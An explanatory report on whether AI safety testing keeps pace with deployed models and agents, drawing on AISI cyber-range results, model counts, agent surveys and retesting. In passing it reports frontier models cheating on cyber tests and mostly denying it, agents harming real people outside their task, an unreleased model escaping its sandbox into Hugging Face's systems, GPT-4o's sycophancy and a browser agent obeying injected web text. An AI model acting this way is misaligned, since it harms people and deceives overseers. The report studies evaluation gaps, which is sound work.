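# Will safety testing keep pace with the number of deployed AI systems?

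## What keeping pace means, and how to calculate it

Safety evaluation is the testing of an AI system for dangerous abilities, harmful behaviour and weak safeguards. An evaluator may measure how much a system would help someone build a weapon, whether it can act on its own in ways that limit human oversight, or how easily a determined user can get past its developer's restrictions. Developers use the results to decide whether to release a model and with what protections. Governments use them to prepare for abilities that may soon be widely available. The field is young. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has one of the largest evaluation teams in the world, began building that team only in November 2023, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*.

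Whether testing keeps pace with AI depends on the ratio of evaluations completed to evaluations due. To calculate that ratio, we first have to decide what one evaluation consists of, what needs one, and how good it must be to count.

### One test from start to finish

In November 2026 AISI tested whether OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, then unreleased, could break into a well-defended company network without human help. The test used a cyber range, a simulated network that a model can attack without harming anyone. This range, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, Zero Energy contained no weak route for models to find, so a model had to discover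 its own way in (AI Security Institute, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*).

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a test network belonging to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections, and its defences include encrypted or signed internal traffic and software that watches each machine for attacks. The model starts on a computer connected to the network, with no login credentials for it. Its goal is to recover the scrambled form of the password for the research section's main administrator account. The testers gave it no further guidance. This goal leaves little room for argument about whether the model succeeded.

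To measure GPT-6.2 Astra's full capability, AISI switched off its cyber safeguards, the training and filters that normally make it refuse to help with hacking. AISI then ran the test 12 times between 10 and 13 November, and the model succeeded every time. The median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and cost $168. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

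The score was compared with the "Critical" level in OpenAI's own risk framework. One of the two ways a model can reach that level is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" in a document dated 17 November, four days after AISI's runs ended. AISI published its findings on 1 December and said they supported the rating, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

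AISI spent much of its technical report on the result's limits. No security team was watching the network, so the test could not show whether the model would escape notice. The network was small and had no cloud services, which is unusual for a company today. One Windows protection was off for technical reasons. A configuration mistake also let the models pose as machines inside the network from the start, which gave them a better position than AISI had intended. But AISI called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", since a larger budget or a human guide might have taken the models further. The test supports the fairly narrow claim that, with its safeguards off, this model can take over a small, hardened network that nobody is guarding. Evaluations typically support only narrow claims like this. In *Early lessons*, AISI described an evaluation as a snapshot of a system's abilities and weaknesses,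 and thought the science too immature to certify any system as safe.

Most evaluations are less dramatic than this one. In many, a model answers questions on a dangerous subject, and a second model grades the answers against an expert's rubric. In others, specialists spend days trying to get harmful help from a system, or researchers compare people who have AI assistance with people who have only a search engine. The question sets are quick and cover many topics. The studies with human subjects are slow, and evaluators cannot run them for every danger.

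### Who runs the tests

Developers do much of the testing themselves. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation (a check for unwanted behaviour) before OpenAI's own staff could use it, and that the company re-runs old attacks on its safeguards to check that the attacks still fail. Government institutes also test some models, chiefly AISI in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States. Among independent organisations, the nonprofit METR measures how well models can do AI research by themselves, and Apollo Research looks for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals the developer did not intend. Private contractors test models too, including Irregular, which tested GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities.

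The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop frontier models, says outside evaluators may check the developer's own work (for instance by repeating its tests), apply methods of their own choosing, or lend the developer expertise and extra hands. Several evaluations may therefore cover the same model. At least three bodies tested GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, Irregular and AISI), so a tally of evaluations would record three or more, while the number of models covered went up by one. Duplicate tests are often worth having, because a second method can catch what the first one missed, but they don't increase the number of models tested.

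### Models, systems, agents and running copies

News reports tend to use "model", "system" and "agent" interchangeably. For an estimate of how much testing is due, the differences are large.

A model is a trained AI program, such as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. A deployed system is a model together with the instructions, tools and safeguards people use it with. GPT-6.2 Astra exists in at least three such forms: the version AISI tested, which had no cyber safeguards; the public version, which has them; and a more permissive version, monitored by OpenAI, for approved security specialists. A hacking test should give different results on each, and AISI warned that its figures do not apply to the public version.

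Additions to a model can matter as much as safeguards. The consulting firm Booz Allen set 18 models to break into a live corporate network, and only Anthropic's Claude Mythos got to the end. The firm then gave the 15th-ranked model an attack harness, which is software that directs a model's work, and the model matched Mythos, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. Clearing the 15th-ranked model based on its first score would have missed what it could do with the harness, so a count of models understates how much there is to test.

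An agent is a system that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps, with limited human involvement. GPT-6.2 Astra worked as an agent on Zero Energy. It received an objective and spent hours running experiments and building its own software.

A running copy is one instance of a system in use. AISI must have run several copies at once, because it finished 12 runs in four days, and at the median length they would have taken more than seven days one after another. A popular system may have a vast number of copies running at any moment. They do not each need an evaluation, because they share the model, instructions and safeguards that the evaluator examined. So figures for "agents in use" can greatly overstate the demand for testing if they count copies. However, a copy that acquires its own tools, instructions or long-term memory is no longer quite the system that anyone tested, and such copies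 may be becoming more common. At some point such a copy becomes a new system, but there is no agreed rule for where that point lies.

### Three senses of keeping pace

Someone who says that testing is keeping pace may mean that every system gets some test (breadth), that each test is thorough enough for the decision based on it (depth), or that a pass or fail shows something true about the system (informativeness).

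The Chinese developer Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The British and American institutes published a joint test of it on 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Testing a major foreign model within a week was an excellent result for breadth, but the depth was modest. The test covered only hacking, and because of how Moonshot hosted the model, the institutes ran only a selection of their cyber tests. They based their overall estimate of its hacking ability on a single set of 41 tasks. CAISI had spent about three weeks on another Chinese model, GLM-5.2. Each assessment would add one to a count of tested models, although CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) runs to 21 pages and also covers general abilities, safeguards and security.

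Depth depends partly on repetition, because a model does not do the same thing every time. Kimi K3 also attempted The Last Ones, an older and easier cyber range with 32 steps, and completed it in one of 10 attempts. If its true success rate is one in ten, a single attempt would miss the ability 90% of the time, and ten attempts would all fail about 35% of the time (0.9^10). An evaluator would need 29 attempts to push the chance of a miss below 5%. Ten attempts therefore seem few for an ability that could do great damage if it worked even once.

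Depth also depends on the kind of work. *Early lessons*, from AISI's first year, describes three levels of testing as the institute's ideal. A light, automated check takes a few days, or one to two weeks with quality control and reporting, and gives low confidence that the evaluator has found the most the system can do. A standard evaluation adds manual work and also takes one to two weeks. The most intensive level adds full attacks by experts and perhaps human studies, and can take several weeks. AISI planned to move up a level only when results from the level below were worrying. This saves a lot of effort, but it works only if the light check does not miss things, which AISI listed as an open question.

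Two competent evaluators can also reach different conclusions about the same model. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concluded that the model's observed abilities did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. In AISI's later tests, GPT-6 Astra took over a hardened network in every completed run. The findings may be compatible, since the targets were different, but someone who read only Irregular's paper would have estimated the danger as lower than someone who read both.

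A test can be broad and deep and still provide very little information. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five frontier models AISI examined for cheating on cyber tasks did cheat. Most of them would not admit it when asked. A score obtained by cheating does not measure the skill the task was meant to require. A test can also become too easy. Both Astra models solved Zero Energy in every completed run, so AISI has to compare them by time and cost instead of success rate. The problem seems to be general. According to Briefly's *Testing can't keep up with rapidly advancing AI systems*, the International AI Safety Report 2026 found that testing methods had not kept up with AI's progress.

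Testing can easily keep pace by one standard while falling behind by another. Kimi K3 was tested promptly but not in depth. GPT-6.2 Astra got 12 long runs on AISI's hardest range, but no other developer's model had been tested on that range when AISI published its results. An evaluator with a fixed staff can usually test more systems by testing each one less thoroughly, so a claim about pace means little without a stated standard.

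### The formulas

Once there is a standard, the arithmetic is simple. The work due in a year is

*demand = (new systems + retests) × work per evaluation*

Retests belong in the formula because a system can change after its evaluation. The AI Security Institute (AISI) lists new tools, extra training and longer memory for text among the reasons to test again, as well as outside discoveries such as a new way around safeguards. A change to the system can substantially affect its results. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved a cyber range called The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and could not finish a second range, which simulates industrial controls. A newer version solved the first range in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10, according to the news report *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.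 Chance alone could explain the rise from 3 to 6, but it is a less likely explanation for the result on the second range, which no model had solved before.

The work per evaluation should include a share of the effort of building the test. The 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra cost roughly $2,000 in model usage, which is trivial compared with the five months spent building Zero Energy. If the test is eventually used on ten models, each will account for half a month of that time. If it stops being useful after the three models tested so far, each will account for about seven weeks.

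Capacity is the work that evaluators can do in a year to the stated standard, and

*coverage = capacity ÷ demand, up to a maximum of 1*

Both quantities need the same unit. Either both are in weeks of staff time, or both are in evaluations, which is the same sum after dividing by the work that each one takes. Whatever evaluators leave undone joins the backlog:

*growth of the backlog = demand − capacity*

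When capacity exceeds demand, the backlog shrinks until it reaches zero. It can also shrink, less desirably, when developers withdraw old systems before anyone has tested them.

Capacity itself depends on several resources at once. An evaluation needs staff, computing, access to the model and a safe place to run it, and plenty of one cannot make up for the lack of another. The number of evaluations that people can complete is therefore

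*throughput = the smallest of (resource available ÷ resource needed per evaluation)*

A hypothetical institute has 300 weeks of staff time a year, and each evaluation takes six of them, so its staff can handle 50 evaluations. Its computing budget covers 200, and developers will give it access for 80. It completes 50 because staff time is the bottleneck. If it doubles its staff, they can handle 100, but it completes only 80 because access becomes the bottleneck. More computing would not increase the number completed, either before or after the staff doubles.

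Bottlenecks in testing can appear suddenly. In August 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people, well outside their task. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) says that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and could not resume most of its testing until around the start of October. During the pause its throughput for those tests was zero, however many staff and computers it had. Testers can also suddenly lose access to new models. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, covered reports in September that the institute would not get to test the two companies' new models, although OpenAI did provide GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

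### An invented example

This example uses made-up numbers to show how the formulas behave over time. In the starting year, 40 new systems need evaluating and 60 retests are due. At six weeks of staff time each, these 100 evaluations would take 600 weeks. Evaluators have 300 weeks available, so they complete 50 evaluations and coverage is 50%. After that, demand doubles every year, while capacity grows by 45% a year, a rate that most organisations would find hard to sustain.

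| Year | Evaluations due | Evaluations completed | Coverage | Backlog at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 50% | 50 |
| 1 | 200 | 73 | 36% | 178 |
| 2 | 400 | 105 | 26% | 472 |
| 3 | 800 | 152 | 19% | 1,120 |

*Invented figures, rounded. Coverage is the year's completed evaluations divided by the year's new demand.*

By year 3 the evaluators do three times as much work as at the start, but they cover less than half as large a share of the evaluations due. They could truthfully report a record number of tests every year, yet the backlog has grown to more than seven years of work at their year-3 rate. The table shows the best case for coverage, because it assumes that they always work on the current year's systems. If they had cleared the 50 overdue evaluations first, they would have completed only about 22 of the 200 that fell due in year 1.

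Coverage falls because it is multiplied by 1.45 ÷ 2, or 0.725, each year, whatever its starting level. If evaluators found a way in year 3 to do each evaluation in half the time, to the same standard, coverage would jump from 19% to 38%, about where it stood in year 1. It would then decline at the same rate as before and be back to 19% a little over two years later. To hold coverage steady by speed alone, evaluators would have to cut the work per evaluation by 27.5% every year. To reach full coverage by year 3, they would need 16 times their original capacity, which means growth of about 150% a year.

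They could also lower the standard by spending two weeks on each evaluation instead of six. They could then test all 200 systems in year 1, so coverage by number of systems would be 100%, but each system would get a third of the scrutiny. Coverage would still fall to 79% in year 2 and 57% in year 3 because demand would keep doubling.

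## How many AI systems there are, and how many have been tested

The formula for demand starts with the number of new systems, which depends heavily on what counts as a system. Perhaps 15 new models a year are trained with nearly as much computing as the largest. Researchers classify several hundred existing models as large-scale. Companies build agents and other products on these models, and anyone who downloads a model can modify it without telling anybody. Public records are fairly good for models but poor for agents.

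### Models

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, keeps the largest public database of AI models. It held over 3,700 models in November 2026, up from over 3,500 in July. The total is a poor guide to how much testing is needed. The database goes back to 1950, so it includes many systems long out of use, and it omits many minor releases because Epoch mainly looks for models that were state of the art, widely cited or widely used.

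Researchers and regulators often use training compute to decide which AI models to focus on. Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model, and it is a rough proxy for what the model can do. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or multiplication. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will exceed two government thresholds. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and the American AI Diffusion Framework set its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26.

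The number of models falls quickly as the compute threshold rises. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP, roughly the scale of GPT-3. A list Epoch compiled up to mid-2025 has 33 models above 10^25 FLOP. Only two of the 33, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, have a numerical estimate above 10^26, and Epoch calls Claude Opus 4's estimate speculative.

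To compile the list, Epoch's researchers went through recent releases from the big developers, the top scorers on public leaderboards, and the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They then estimated each model's training compute, which was often hard because many developers no longer publish the details needed. Epoch rates nine of its 33 entries as high-precision and ten as speculative, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For some of the others, the researchers inferred compute from test scores. On models whose compute they knew, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It put Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which is below the EU's threshold of 10^25. Epoch also names 22 models that are probably below 10^25 but might not be. The true count in mid-2025 could therefore have been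 as high as 55, or somewhat lower than 33 if some of the speculative entries are wrong.

What counts as one model depends partly on convention. Epoch counts training runs. It treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as a single model, because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further, and it ignores modified copies of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. This keeps the count manageable, but evaluators may need to test the versions separately.

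European regulators also have to decide what counts as a separate model. The AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of each general-purpose model's training data. OpenAI published one for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that failed every attempt at AISI's Zero Energy range. According to AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, OpenAI may not have to publish a second summary if it built Sol on Luna, unless the differences are large enough to make Sol a separate model. Outsiders don't know whether OpenAI built Sol on Luna, so they can't tell whether the two count as separate models under the Act.

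Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are even harder to track. In October 2024, almost half of the models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP had downloadable weights, according to Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models*. If that share still held in May 2025, there were about 150 such models. Each can have any number of modified versions, including some retrained to refuse fewer requests. People can keep these versions on private computers, so counting those on a public website gives only a minimum.

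Counts of released models also leave out those that developers keep internal. In 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The model was in internal testing and OpenAI did not plan to release it, according to Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), an article about how the law treats unreleased models. Although the model had already caused harm outside the company, the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, so it is unclear whether the Act's testing duties apply to a model like this one.

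### How the Kumar and Manning forecast works

Kumar and Manning first projected how much computing power would be available for AI each year until 2028. They then estimated the share that developers would use for training rather than for other work, such as running models for users. They allocated this training compute among models of different sizes, and divided the amount for each size by what one model of that size needs to get the number of models. For example, 5 × 10^26 FLOP is enough to train five models of 10^26 FLOP or 50 models of 10^25 FLOP.

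In a hypothetical example, developers have 10^27 FLOP for training in year 1 and four times as much in year 2. They train the same number of models in both years and divide the compute among them in the same proportions.

| Size relative to the largest | Models trained each year | FLOP per model, year 1 | FLOP per model, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 5 | 10^26 | 4 × 10^26 |
| One fifth | 15 | 2 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^25 |
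| One twenty-fifth | 50 | 4 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^25 |

*Invented figures.*

Twenty of the new models exceed 10^25 FLOP of training compute in year 1. All 70 do in year 2, although developers trained no more models than in year 1. But the number of models within a factor of ten of the largest model's training compute is 20 in both years, because that threshold rises with the largest model.

Kumar and Manning started from about 30 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP in April 2025. Their median forecast was 77 by the end of 2026 (with a range of 51 to 119) and 165 by the end of 2028 (103 to 306), which implies about 28 new models a year until the end of 2026 and about 44 a year after that. They expected 45 to 148 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028. But they expected the number of new models within a factor of ten of the largest training run to stay almost flat, at 14 to 16 a year.

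An institute that tested only models near the frontier would therefore have about 15 new ones to test each year. Its workload would grow only if each model took more work or needed more retests. A regulator responsible for every model above 10^25 FLOP would have about three times as many new models by 2028, as well as a growing stock of old ones.

Counting only models within a factor of ten of the largest training run keeps the number for evaluators to test flat, but it may leave out models that matter. The largest known run is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP according to Epoch AI, so the cutoff is now about 5 × 10^25. GPT-4, at 2.1 × 10^25, falls below it. Epoch estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, even a record-breaking model drops out of the count after about 17 months, although it may still be in use and will still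 have any dangerous abilities it had before. Developers also keep getting more out of the same compute, so a model trained with 10^25 FLOP in 2028 will probably be much more capable than one trained with that amount in 2023.

### Checking the forecast

Epoch made a forecast a month later using a different method. Its researchers projected the size of the largest training run from investment, chip prices and training time, then assumed that the sizes of other models relative to the largest would be distributed much as they had been since 2010. Their median forecast was about 30 notable models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. A conservative scenario, in which investment levels off, gave about 10 models for 2027 and 61 for 2030, while an aggressive scenario, in which investment booms, gave about 80 and 528.

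If the number of models grew steadily between Epoch AI's two median figures, it would reach about 120 by the end of 2028, near the upper end of Kumar and Manning's range. Epoch AI was less sure about the number of models near the frontier. It expected 11 new models in 2030 to use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute, with 3 in its conservative scenario and 56 in its aggressive one. The figure of about 15 a year is therefore less certain than Kumar and Manning's narrow range implies. If computing power spreads to many more developers, evaluators could have several times as many frontier models to test.

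Checking the forecast properly would require a full count of the models above 10^25 FLOP in late 2026, but Epoch's public list is incomplete. It still had 33 models in November 2026 and omits Grok 4. Kumar and Manning's range for the end of the year starts at 51, so either developers have released at least 18 more such models since mid-2025 or the forecast was too high.

The indirect evidence favours the forecast. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models were expected to pass the EU's threshold in the following months. Adding a few tens to 33 gives a total within the forecast range. More companies also seem to be involved than some experts had planned for. The drafters of the safety chapter in the EU's code of practice assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to meet its strictest duties, according to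 a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. In August 2026, according to Huxiu, the European Commission sent more than 30 providers requests for information, the first of which focused on systemic risk. The Commission did not publish the full list, and some of the recipients may have no model above the threshold.

Changing definitions will complicate later comparisons. In July 2026 Epoch AI defined a frontier model as one that was among the ten largest by training compute at release. By November it had narrowed the definition to the five largest. A count using the new definition could fall sharply even if developers had released as many models as before.

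### Agents and the products built on models

The most careful survey of agents covers only the prominent ones. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, used AI research tools to find 95 candidates and then selected 30 by three sets of criteria:

- **Agency.** An agent had to work with little supervision, break a broad goal into steps, make changes through a computer and cope with vague instructions.
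- **Impact.** The agent needed a large public following, or its developer had to be worth at least $1 billion or belong to one of several groups active in AI safety and transparency.
- **Practicality.** Members of the public had to be able to use it for general tasks without programming skills. This ruled out companies' internal agents and specialised ones such as GitHub Copilot.

The 30 agents that qualified by the end of 2025 were 12 chat assistants with tools, 5 agents that operate a web browser and 13 products for automating office work. The total number of agents is far larger. Staufer and colleagues mention an online directory that listed over 600 "agentic" systems and products in 2025. They also cite a McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies from that summer, in which 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. The survey does not show how many agents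 there are, because a company with one trial counts the same as one with hundreds of agents. Many of the 13 office products are tools that customers use to build their own agents, so one entry in the index can represent many agents.

Nearly all of the 30 agents run on just three families of models: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The main exceptions are agents from Chinese developers that use their own models. This may make evaluation less work, because evaluators can learn something about most of the agents by testing a few models. But many of the risks come from an agent's tools, memory and permissions. In 2025, for example, security researchers found that Perplexity's Comet, which browses the web for its user, could mistake text on a malicious web page for commands and carry them out. Comet was among the most autonomous agents in the index, and users had little chance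 to step in once it had started a task. A test of the underlying model alone could easily have missed how much damage this flaw could do, because that depends on what the agent has permission to do.

Few developers have published tests of the whole agent. Staufer and colleagues found agent-specific safety evaluations for only four of the 30 agents (13%): ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. All four come from the companies behind the three model families. The developers of 25 of the 30 agents had published no results from internal safety tests. The researchers found evidence of third-party testing for three: Anthropic's Claude, ChatGPT and Codex.

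They also looked for eight kinds of safety information on each agent, such as its safeguards, test results and known incidents. Of the 240 entries, 135 (56%) were empty. The empty share was highest for the office products (66%) and lowest for the chat assistants (44%). Only Claude Code had information of all eight kinds. Coverage is probably lower among the hundreds of agents outside the index, since many come from smaller companies with less money for testing.

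### What silence shows

An agent with an empty entry may still have been tested. Staufer and colleagues read only public documents and ran no tests themselves. They wrote "None found" when they found nothing, and "None" only when they could confirm that something did not exist. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. Some testing is mentioned publicly but not described. For example, a security firm called PacketLabs tried to break into HubSpot's Breeze, a tool for building business agents, but HubSpot has not published the methods or the results. Other companies may have done similar work without mentioning it.

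Some of the missing safety tests may have been run but not published. The EU requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and in August 2026 AIAL counted 39 published summaries and 20 missing ones. Every model has training data, so the 20 gaps are purely failures of disclosure.

Still, the lack of a published result is some evidence that a test did not happen, because a company with a good result has a reason to publish it. Nine of the 30 agents had published scores for ability, often without any safety results. The 13% is best read as the minimum share tested, and the true share is unknown. An unpublished test is of little more use than no test to a customer or regulator deciding whether to trust an agent.

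### Tests of social impact

Better data exist on a related kind of testing, of models' social effects. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) examined 186 reports that developers published when they released a model, and 248 sources published after release, mostly by third parties. It scored each report from 0 to 3 on seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental impact and the working conditions of people who label data. A 0 meant that the report had nothing on the subject, and a 3 meant that it gave enough detail for a reader to understand and interpret the test.

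Developers' reports averaged 0.77 for how fully they described their tests, and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64. This overstates the difference in effort, because the researchers found the third-party work by searching for each subject. A paper about bias will naturally describe its bias tests in detail, while a developer's report gets a 0 for every subject it leaves out. The scores also don't measure how good the tests were.

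The trend among developers is better evidence, because it compares similar documents over time. The quarterly figures from Reuel and colleagues average about 0.84 for the 17 models from 2022 and about 0.42 for the 47 models from the first nine months of 2025. The typical report became half as detailed as the sample grew, which is what one would expect if testing were falling behind the number of models. But the researchers' interviews with developers suggest that priorities mattered at least as much as workload. One interviewee said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us." Another described the environment as a touchy subject that companies would rather not report on.

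These findings may not carry over to tests for dangerous abilities. Reuel and colleagues left out developers' joint evaluations with AISI, METR and Apollo Research because those evaluations cover other subjects, such as biological weapons. Developers may test more carefully for dangers that could stop a release.

Third parties can make up for only part of what developers leave out. They concentrate on popular models, mostly American and then Chinese, so models from other countries get much less attention. Some subjects are also almost impossible to study from outside. For example, only a developer knows how many people labelled its data and on what terms, and just 8% of the developers' reports had any information on this.

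## Retesting after changes, and what software testing debt shows

Developers' reports and surveys of AI agents can show whether a system was ever tested, but not whether it has changed since. Developers often change deployed systems, and a test result strictly applies only to the version tested. Some changes, such as a reworded instruction or an extra tool, don't alter the model itself, so anyone who tracks only model releases will miss them.

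### Two updates that changed behaviour

In March and April 2026 many users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, complained that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the decline to three changes:

- On 4 March Anthropic reduced how much the model reasoned by default, because long waits made the program seem frozen. It reversed the change on 7 April after complaints.
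- On 26 March it shipped a change that should have cleared old reasoning once from any session left idle for over an hour. Because of a bug, the program went on clearing it at every later turn, and the model lost track of why it was doing things. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.
- On 16 April it added an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. This hurt the quality of the code, and Anthropic removed it four days later.

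All three changes were to the product around the models. The API that other companies' software uses to reach the same models was unaffected, so an evaluator who tested through the API would have found nothing wrong.

Anthropic's own tests also missed the problems. The new instruction passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic detected the harm only later, when it removed lines from the instructions to see what each one did and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. The memory bug got past human reviewers, automated reviewers and several layers of software tests. Each change also affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. At first Anthropic had trouble telling the complaints from ordinary variation in feedback.

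These were failures of quality rather than safety, but an earlier case at OpenAI came closer to a safety failure. In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. The combined model also did well in standard tests and with the small group of users who tried it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and launched the update anyway. The company began withdrawing the update three days after completing the launch.

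OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. Roughly 15 new models near the frontier come out each year. If each received five such updates, evaluators would have about 75 retests to do as well as the 15 first tests, not counting retests after changes to instructions or tools.

### Tests for new abilities and regression tests

A capability test checks whether a system can do things it could not do before. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* says such a test should start with a low pass rate, to leave room to measure improvement. A regression test checks that old behaviour still holds, so its pass rate should be close to 100%, and any fall suggests something has broken. AISI was testing for new abilities when it re-ran its cyber ranges on a newer version of Claude Mythos, while OpenAI tests for regressions when it re-runs old attacks on its safeguards. A capability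 test that systems nearly always pass can become a regression test, so a test that is too easy to rank models may still be useful.

Average scores are a poor substitute for regression tests. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared old and new versions of small open-weight models on the same questions. In the five main comparisons, average accuracy rose by between 4 and 20 percentage points, but every new version failed some questions that the old one had answered correctly. On one set of programming problems, the old versions solved between 43 and 125, and the new versions got 10 to 17 of those wrong, which was at least 8% of the old successes in each comparison.

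*RADE* (2026) proposes a simple way to find such changes. An evaluator sends the same requests to both versions of a system and calculates

*drift = the share of requests for which the type of outcome differs*

The response types might be answering, refusing and passing the request to a human. Suppose that, out of 1,000 requests, a new version refuses 20 that the old one answered and answers 10 that the old one refused. The refusal rate has risen by only one percentage point, but the drift is 3%, and the evaluator knows which 30 requests to look at. The 10 new answers may matter most. But the measure would have missed GPT-4o's sycophancy, because it doesn't detect changes in the content of answers.

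An unchanged system can fail regression tests by chance. If it passes each of 100 independent tests 99% of the time, at least one test will fail in 63% of runs (1 − 0.99^100). Evaluators therefore have to repeat tests to tell a real change from bad luck. In a small manual check, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that database code from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. The paper suggests that the infrastructure may have changed without notice, but a single failure could also be chance.

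### Technical debt and testing debt

Software developers have dealt with overdue work of this kind for decades. The programmer Ward Cunningham compared it to debt in a 1992 report on WyCash, a program for managing investments. *Managing Technical Debt* quotes the central line: "Shipping first-time code is like going into debt." *Visualizing the revisions to Ward Cunningham's famous essay on the debt metaphor* (benforeva, 2023) reproduces the report with Cunningham's later changes of wording. Cunningham argued that a little debt speeds up development, provided that programmers soon repay it by rewriting the code. Until they do, the time they spend on code that doesn't quite suit the task is interest on the debt, and enough debt can bring a whole engineering organisation to a standstill.

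Cunningham applied the idea of debt to immature designs, and later writers extended it to testing. Testing debt consists of tests that developers skip or postpone, at the risk that faults will take more work to find later. *Understanding Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Test Code* (2025) lists forms of it from earlier research, including deferred tests, missing tests and tests that nobody has automated. Developers sometimes admit to such shortcuts in code comments. *A First Look at the Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Test Code* (2025) counts 39 comments about skipped tests and 26 about limited ones. One programmer had successfully tested a function on a billion numbers, but cut the test to a million because the full version took about five minutes.

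The evidence that postponed testing creates more work later is weaker than the term "debt" implies. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) examined 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014 and found that problems fixed in a later phase did not consistently take more effort than problems fixed soon after they arose. *Is Self-Admitted Technical Debt Tested?* (2026) covers 5,175 cases, across eight Java projects, in which developers removed a shortcut they had admitted to. Developers added a test aimed at the repaired code in only 3.4% of cases, but new bugs followed within 30 days about as often with added tests (1.72%) as without (1.89%). The tests may still have helped, but the comparison would hide the benefit if developers added them mainly to the hardest repairs.

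So the cost of a repair doesn't seem to rise at a fixed rate when a test is late. For a deployed AI system, the main problem with delay may be the harm the system can do while its test is overdue, which matters even if the eventual repair is no more expensive.

### Changes multiplied by tests

Testing debt builds up quickly when a developer wants to run every test on every change. The number of test runs is then

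*test runs = changes × tests*

Both numbers tend to grow. New features need new tests, and teams add tests for old failures. A training course from Anthropic advises teams to turn each incident into a permanent regression test, and to run the whole set whenever someone changes the instructions or skills that steer an agent. After the Claude Code problems, Anthropic also decided to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to the agent's main instructions, so the number of models is a third factor in how much testing is needed.

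In the example below, changes and tests both double from one period to the next.

| Period | Changes | Tests | Runs if every change gets every test | Runs if changes are grouped into 20 batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 20,000 |
| 2 | 200 | 2,000 | 400,000 | 40,000 |
| 3 | 400 | 4,000 | 1,600,000 | 80,000 |

*Invented figures.*

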